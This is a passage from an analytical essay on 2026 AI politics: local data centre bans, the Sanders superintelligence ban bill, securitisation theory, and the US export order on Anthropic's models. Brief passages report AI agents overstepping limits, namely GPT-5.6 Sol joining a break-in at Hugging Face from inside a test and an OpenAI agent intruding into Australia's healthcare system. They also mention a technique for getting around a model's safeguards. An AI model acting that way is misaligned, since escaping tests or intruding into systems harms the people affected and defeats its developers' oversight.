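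The wording of the measures doesn't show how many voters were also thinking of catastrophe, because someone afraid of extinction and someone afraid of a higher electricity bill would vote for the same measure. A poll could distinguish these voters by asking whether they would accept a data centre that was silent, used little water and lowered their bills. Those who still refused would be more likely to object to AI itself.

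Local restrictions on data centers have done little so far to slow AI down, and a developer that loses in one town can usually try another. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027.

### Protests and membership

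Protests specifically about catastrophic risk have been small. About 60 people gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, at what PauseAI described as its largest protest up to then. That September, a handful of activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These protests came before the break-in of July 2026, so they are a poor guide to how many people would turn out now.

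Membership is even harder to measure. Campaign groups gather supporters through mailing lists and public chat servers, which people can join in seconds and never visit again. A count of everyone on PauseAI's server would have included the man accused of attacking Altman's house. Dues, volunteer hours or repeated attendance would be better measures, but reliable figures are scarce. The 134,000 signatures on the superintelligence statement at least show that sympathy is much wider than active membership.

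### Bills after the summer's incidents

The most ambitious bill in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) says Sanders introduced it on 3 September, whereas the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the two men unveiled it on 23 September. NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) helps explain the difference, since it noted at the time of the first announcement that the full text was not yet available. That announcement came five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Sanders was responding to the July break-in and similar incidents at other companies. Coxon's warning therefore can't have caused the proposal, though it probably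 brought it more attention.

The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, developers would need the department's approval before deploying an advanced system. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and a court could dissolve a company that broke the law. The United States would also have to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to prevent other countries from building superintelligence.

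According to MeriTalk, the bill's summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is much broader than the usual meaning because it includes AI that only equals people. On the day of the first announcement, Brockman said that OpenAI's new model, Astra, might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks. If he was right, the ban might apply to a product already on sale.

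Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who thought the present course would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress and had not become law by early December. If it did not pass before that Congress ended in January 2027, it would expire, and Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it. In the new Congress, they would have an ally in Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan after calling for a ban on superintelligence and a federal agency for AI. But in his campaign, El-Sayed connected AI mainly to jobs and the cost of living.

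Less drastic proposals have better prospects. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants to slow. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Among other things, they plan to quickly determine the causes of serious AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond.

Even a sympathetic Congress may move slowly. Some Democrats want a special committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that future heads of existing committees were lobbying against the idea to protect their own authority. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election. The Democrats will have 56, and Trump can veto whatever passes. This process favors opponents of regulation because they can stop a bill by winning at any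 one stage.

### Apathy and obstruction

The midterms make it very hard to call the American public apathetic about AI. People collected signatures, voted against data centres in dozens of towns, and elected candidates who promised to restrain the industry. But there is much less evidence that many of them acted because of catastrophic risk. Those who clearly have are mostly a small group of campaigners, donors, legislators and AI company employees. Voting for a local ban also requires little sacrifice from most residents, although the town may lose tax revenue and some jobs. The public still looks fairly apathetic about extinction, judging by both its votes and its answers to pollsters.

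Industry has only partly succeeded in blocking regulation. Companies lobbied against state bills that could have stopped a company from releasing a model, and those bills either died or lost that power before a governor signed them. But CCIA failed to stop Connecticut from passing a broad AI law in 2026, and the Senate rejected the ten-year moratorium almost unanimously. In Utah the visible opponent was the White House, which may have shared the industry's views without being persuaded. Anthropic supported SB 53 and paid for much of the campaign for stricter rules.

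Companies have helped to weaken the strictest rules but have been unable to prevent regulation altogether. The next Congress should be a harder test of this. Its new members know that opposing data centres wins votes, but they have much less reason to think that preventing a catastrophe does. A law that lowers electricity bills without restricting the training of advanced models might satisfy most of the voters who elected them.

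## Attempts to make AI a security matter in government

An American government department can act on AI within a day if it treats it as a matter of national security, while Congress may take years to pass a law. The Commerce Department acted on these grounds in June 2026 to keep Anthropic's two most advanced models from foreigners, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer in the world. Officials who have warned that AI endangers everyone have so far followed up with declarations, talks and ordinary rules.

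### How American institutions describe the danger

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analysed 25 "speech acts" about AI from the United States. The study covers government documents, statements by technical and scientific organisations, and press articles. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tagged passages with thirty codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

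The study looked for two kinds of security language in 25 texts. One was threat-based, as in the Copenhagen School's account of securitisation. The other was risk-based and roughly matches what Corry calls riskification, though the study counts it as a form of securitisation. Two of the texts used neither kind and treated AI as a matter of normal politics.

Government documents discussed both regulation and militarisation, but in different proportions. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, regulation accounted for 20.3 per cent of the codes assigned to the text and militarisation for 1.6 per cent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, the figures were 3.3 per cent and 10.7 per cent. The report referred to China 696 times. Across the whole corpus, talk of catastrophe and talk of enemies mostly occurred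 in different passages. "Catastrophic" appeared with "control" 41 times and never with "militarization", while "adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an institution's job explains much of this, since defence bodies look for enemies and civilian departments look for things to regulate. They also suggest that the president's party matters, because most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call this second explanation inconclusive. Their main comparison cannot separate the two, because the commission was a security body reporting under Trump and the White House order came from a civilian office under Biden.

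Scientists and technical organisations usually described AI as a danger to humanity. The study finds risk-based language in three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings of scientists who want international rules. It classes the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 as threat-based because it mentions extinction and lists AI alongside nuclear war. Another coder could reasonably disagree, since the statement contains the phrase "mitigating the risk" and includes no enemy or particular measure.

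The study reports no test of agreement between coders. It also selected government documents that already discussed security or risk, so it cannot show how much official talk about AI is about security. Because it covers only what speakers said, its counts do not distinguish a threat-based report that nobody in power accepted from one that changed policy. The study does show that by 2024 Americans had at least two ways of describing AI as a security issue, which pointed to different remedies.

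### Why distant AI may be easier to present as a threat

Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, proposes a reason why AI systems that states build for defence and intelligence become a security matter more readily than commercial systems sold to the public. The argument draws on construal-level theory in psychology, which holds that people think about distant things abstractly and nearby things concretely. A programmer who uses a chatbot every day knows where it fails and will compare an official's warning with her own experience. Hardly anyone has used a rival country's secret military AI, so there is little to contradict an official who calls it a threat to survival.

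According to Max, commercial AI becomes easier to securitise as it gets closer to giving a decisive military advantage, as governments classify the work, and as rivalry with another country makes audiences more receptive. Governments can make securitisation easier themselves, because classifying research removes the everyday experience of AI that audiences would otherwise weigh against official warnings.

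The argument is plausible, but Max leaves testing it to future research. Later events have also weakened its main analogy, which comes from a 2020 article by the political scientist Tom Casier. Casier found that the European Union and Russia kept trading, including in gas, despite their political hostility. Max treats this as a stable arrangement that the politics of AI might resemble, but Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Europe soon gave up most of its Russian gas.

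Wæver holds that familiar dangers are easier to present as threats, which seems to imply the opposite, since superintelligence has never harmed anyone. Both views could be right if abstract AI becomes alarming mainly when it belongs to a familiar enemy.

### The dispute over "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness", published in June 2024, presented China as the enemy in a race to build superintelligence. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI and went on to found an AI investment firm. He argued that AI might match human AI researchers by about 2027, and that thousands of automated researchers would then quickly produce superintelligence. He believed that whoever had it first would gain a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. He also warned that American laboratories guarded their models so poorly that China could steal the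 crucial one at the last moment. He therefore expected and wanted the US government to take over the work in a secret programme he called "the Project".

Aschenbrenner argued for racing partly on safety grounds. He thought researchers could probably learn to control superintelligence, but that they might need to pause for some months at the most dangerous stage. A country would have time to do this if it were one or two years ahead, but not if its lead were only a month or two. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that his essay presents the "free world" as the thing to protect, with the United States as its representative and China as the threat. They class the essay as national securitisation, even though "free world" is a broader label.

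Gideon Futerman, who works on existential risk, replied that describing the problem this way made it worse for humanity. He relied on Nathan Sears's finding that attempts to protect humanity fail when great powers put national security first. He also counted 31 mentions of national security in the essay and six of humanity, though word counts prove little about what a writer values. Futerman had stronger objections.

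Futerman objected that Aschenbrenner presented the race as something any well-informed official would see coming, when his essay could itself help start the spiral of competition that Sears had described. Futerman also doubted that a government would ever use its lead to slow down. The United States went on building the atomic bomb after the German project had failed, and during the Cold War it feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. Officials who have justified a programme as a race for survival will find it hard to say that there is time to slow down.

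His most serious objection was that if superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival that saw it coming would have a motive to attack before it was finished. Aschenbrenner's case for winning the race depends on the weapon being decisive, but a more decisive weapon would also give rivals a stronger motive to attack a country they saw winning.

Futerman wanted governments to consider a moratorium, which Aschenbrenner had dismissed in a few words. Futerman thought a moratorium might be easier to agree on than the control of atomic energy was in 1946, because nobody has superintelligence yet and so neither side would have to disarm first. That removes one obstacle, but each side would still need to check that the other had stopped.

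Readers raised several objections to Futerman's reply. One agreed that Aschenbrenner was wrong to call his conclusion inevitable, but pointed out that the opposite conclusion was not inevitable either, and still thought Aschenbrenner more likely to be right. Another said that Futerman had left out Aschenbrenner's confidence that researchers could solve the control problem quickly, and that Aschenbrenner's argument for a lead makes little sense without it. A third pointed out that Futerman had called national securitisation dangerous by definition, although a definition cannot establish a fact about the world. Futerman conceded that he had worded this badly, and that states might act effectively even when macrosecuritisation fails.

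The hardest objection came from a reader who argued that, with Trump likely to return to office and JD Vance as his running mate, national security officials might be the only people who could persuade Republicans to take AI risk seriously. The reader asked what the alternative was if neither a moratorium nor a humanity-wide agreement was available. Futerman answered that technical standards, testing and legal duties did not require an emergency, and that national securitisation could destroy support for them. This answer is reasonable for measures that already have some support, but it is less persuasive to someone who believes that superintelligence is three years away and that routine rules will not be enough.

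Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells take a middle position. They argue that what a security measure does matters more than whose survival it is meant to protect (the "referent object"). A government that makes companies guard their models against Chinese spies also keeps those models from terrorists. A government that fears biological attacks on its own citizens may require safeguards that protect everyone. But if governments mainly want to beat each other, they will take more risks and find it harder to agree on limits. (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells thank Futerman for his comments, so the two criticisms of racing are not fully independent.) Their argument suggests judging each official act by what it required as well as by whose survival it was meant to protect.

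### Chips, a declaration and two new names

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Max treats this as a successful securitisation because it turned an ordinary supply chain into a strategic weapon. The referent object was the United States, and the audience included allied governments whose companies make the machines. The Netherlands and Japan adopted similar controls in 2023. But the department acted under an existing export law, so the measure was not exceptional by Floyd's criterion. The US government also did not consistently treat the matter as one of survival. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

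The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 had a wider referent object. At Britain's AI Safety Summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They described many of the risks as international and promised to cooperate on them. The governments that signed were also the audience, so the audience accepted the claim, at least in words, though the risk they accepted was catastrophic and not specifically existential. They promised no exceptional measures, only to build scientific understanding, develop "risk-based policies" and meet again.

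In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change put more emphasis on protecting the nation and its citizens. It needed no vote and gave the institute no emergency powers.

The American institute followed in June, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept the job of testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but in announcing the change, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. His announcement was closer to desecuritisation. A year later, he signed the order against Anthropic.

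By November 2026 the American centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts its funding at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. The figure excludes whatever American defence and intelligence agencies spend on the same dangers, but it does not suggest that the civilian government saw AI as a threat to the country's survival.

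### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received a letter from the US government at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order did not cover Americans, but Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not reliably screen users by nationality.

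Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick's letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited § 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs a licence. American export law can treat showing a technology to a foreigner in California as an export, so an export order could apply inside Anthropic's own offices.

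Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, and it had seen a demonstration of the technique finding a few minor software flaws that were already known. It said other public models could find the same flaws without the technique. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the government had heard about the technique from a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and the government published nothing that would let outsiders judge who was right.

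The department allowed a group of American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 from 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Lutnick said in a letter that Anthropic had promised to deter and address security risks, and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). Neither side explained what had changed technically.

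The referent object, the thing to be protected, was plainly the nation. The audience is harder to identify, because Congress had already delegated the power and nobody had to be persuaded before the letter went out. The companies' responses look more like obedience than acceptance. Anthropic complied but disputed the reason. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration had approved, but said such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

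Whether the order was exceptional depends on how much weight one gives to its legal form. Existing, non-emergency legislation appeared to allow it, and the 2018 Act mentions informing a person that a licence is required as one kind of interim control. By Floyd's criterion, the order was therefore probably normal. But Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called it unprecedented, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described it as an escalation. Ghaffary and Eastland report that it raised doubts about whether export controls can lawfully govern access to a model. A private letter that takes a product away from customers worldwide, without published reasons or a hearing, also has much of what the Copenhagen School meant by breaking the rules of the game. The order therefore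 seems borderline. The case also exposes a weakness in Floyd's criterion, because a legislature can make almost any measure count as normal by delegating broad powers in advance.

The order did not address loss of control. Limiting who can use a model cannot stop it from escaping its developer. In July, weeks after the government had limited who could use GPT-5.6 Sol, the model took part in the break-in at Hugging Face from inside a test OpenAI was running.

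Some people suspected that the administration had other motives. In March, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a failed contract negotiation, and the company was suing the Pentagon. There is no public evidence that this dispute influenced the June order, but secrecy makes such suspicions hard to dispel. The dispute illustrates Wæver's worry that officials can use a security label for their own ends.

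### An accord and a dialogue

Trump called fear of AI a hoax on 14 September 2026. By the end of the month, his government had made two agreements about AI.

On 25 September, after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Each government was the other's audience, and both accepted that AI was dangerous enough to talk about. The referent object was probably each country's own safety, with some recognition of a shared danger. The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which made an accidental war less likely without limiting anyone's weapons. The agreement is mild evidence against the strongest version of Futerman's argument, since two governments that both wanted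 to win still cooperated. But they have not agreed to slow down, which is the kind of cooperation he thought a race would prevent.

Four days later, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It is unclear who it is meant to protect, because audits can protect customers, shareholders, the nation or everyone. The companies, as the audience, accepted a set of management practices, but signing did not require them or Trump to agree that anyone's survival was at stake.

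### Warnings from London and the Senate

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, gave the clearest recent warning by a head of government. On 30 November he read to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, from a letter the AI Security Institute had sent him. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes the letter's conclusion that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute believed this but called it highly uncertain. It was evidently still interested in loss of control after its change of name.

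Burnham told the MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". He called on nations to "draw a line in the sand" and insist that humans always keep control of AI, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. This makes human control, and so humanity, the main referent object. But he also had a national reason to worry, because an attack that he said was "enabled using AI tools" had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and more AI-assisted attacks had been reported in Britain in November than in the previous six months combined.

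The measures Burnham announced were ordinary. He created a Cabinet committee on AI, and a bill to toughen cyber security will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to sign a "Manchester compact" at a summit that November. The compact would commit them to keeping AI under human control, telling governments and the public about risks, letting independent experts check developers, and keeping the technology from people who would misuse it. The MPs can question him but have no emergency powers to grant, so the other G20 governments are the audience that matters, and they had barely had time to respond. The Associated Press contrasted Burnham's position with Trump's dismissal of international guardrails.

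Two days after the committee hearing, news reports quoted Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, as saying he was "incredibly worried". A radio interviewer had asked him about an expert who lay awake worrying about human extinction. LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* adds that he immediately went on to argue for building AI in Britain, "shaped by our values", so that the country would not depend on foreign companies. Futerman criticised the same shift from humanity to the nation in Aschenbrenner, though Narayan named no enemy. Narayan also asked for no exceptional measures. He was speaking to the general public, and nobody has measured their reaction.

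Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that on 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and a threat to "the very future existence of the human race". Although he called the emergency "national", he presented humanity as what needed protecting. According to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, he supported the claim with expert estimates and recent incidents, including an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's healthcare system. He also mentioned jobs, privacy, children and democracy.

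The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* describes Sanders's speech as a call for Trump to act, but the passage it quotes demands action from Congress. The "Mr. President" in the quotation is how senators address whoever is chairing the Senate. Under a 1976 law, only the president can declare a national emergency, so the speech had no legal effect. Sanders wants a ban on superintelligence, which would be an exceptional measure. Congress has not accepted his demand, and IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* says he plans to reintroduce his bill in January.

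Around the same time, Anthropic went further than any of these governments when Dario Amodei announced that it would hold back its most advanced work for safety reasons. Common Dreams described this as a halt to developing its most advanced models, while IBTimes UK described only a delay in training the next one.

### The acts compared

The table applies the four questions of the securitisation test to each act. Where officials needed no one's agreement, the third column lists those who had to comply or cooperate.

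| Act | Referent object | Audience | Did it accept? | Exceptional measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls, October 2022 | United States | Allied governments, chip companies | Largely | No, under existing law |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | People everywhere | 28 countries and the EU | Yes, in words | No |
| British institute renamed, February 2025 | Britain and its citizens | Government and AI companies | No formal decision needed | No |
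| American institute renamed, June 2025 | American security and technological lead | Government and AI companies | No formal decision needed | No |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | United States | Anthropic and other developers | Complied, but disputed the reason | Borderline; lifted after 18 days |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | Each country, perhaps both together | The two governments | Agreed to talk | No |
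| White House accord, September 2026 | Unclear | Six companies | Yes, voluntarily | No |
| Burnham's warning, November 2026 | Humanity, and British services | Parliament and the G20 | Too early to tell | No |
| Narayan's interview, December 2026 | Humanity, then Britain's independence | The public | Unknown | No |
| Sanders's speech, December 2026 | Humanity | Congress | Not so far | No, though he asked for one |

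These entries are not a random sample of what governments have done about AI. They leave out most countries and nearly everything China has done at home, and any such list would miss secret programmes. Several entries also depend on judgement, especially the referent object of the accord.

### Four ways to read the record

The case that these attempts have failed is strongest in Washington. Scientists and company heads have told American leaders for more than three years that AI might end humanity, but the president has called the fear a hoax and Congress has passed no law in response. Sears judges attempts by whether states have done enough to reduce or neutralise the danger, and by that standard every humanity-wide attempt in the table has failed so far. But the standard does not distinguish unfinished attempts from defeated ones. It also does not count partial progress such as that at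 Bletchley, where dozens of governments, including the American and Chinese ones, accepted that a catastrophe was possible.

Another possible conclusion is that AI has become a security matter, but only for the nation. The two most coercive acts in the table, the chip controls and the June order, both aimed to keep AI from foreigners, as Sears and Futerman would have predicted. Yet the United States has been half-hearted about treating AI as a security matter even on its own behalf. It sold exceptions to the chip controls and withdrew the June order in less than three weeks. It also hasn't publicly set up anything like Aschenbrenner's Project, although in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended one modelled on the Manhattan Project.

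Riskification fits more of the entries than any other reading. The Bletchley signatories promised risk-based policies, the companies agreed to audits, and Burnham wants incident reports and independent checks. California and New York have responded to the possibility of catastrophe with disclosure rules. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would mostly welcome this, because they think managing risk makes international cooperation easier than confronting an enemy does. The reading is imperfect because riskification means lasting precautions, and several of these measures are only promises. A company can abandon a voluntary audit when it becomes inconvenient. Riskification may also be the wrong response if the danger is as close as Sanders believes.

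Finally, the process may be unfinished. Three of the ten entries date from a single week at the end of 2026, and a new Congress meets in January. But without a deadline, no evidence can refute the claim that a process is still under way. Ruzicka described climate securitisation as failing for decades, and an observer could have called it unfinished at any point in that time.

Most governments have responded to AI mainly by riskification, while the United States has occasionally used stronger powers for national ends. The attempt to make AI a security matter on behalf of humanity has so far failed in Washington, but Britain's prime minister now accepts much of the claim and has a plan to persuade others. The G20 summit of November 2027 is a reasonable deadline for judging the attempt. If the compact commits the United States and China to inspections or to limits on their own most advanced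 systems, the attempt will have achieved something it never has before. If the compact only repeats the promises made at Bletchley four years earlier, despite several serious incidents since, it will be hard to argue that the attempt is still unfinished rather than failed.
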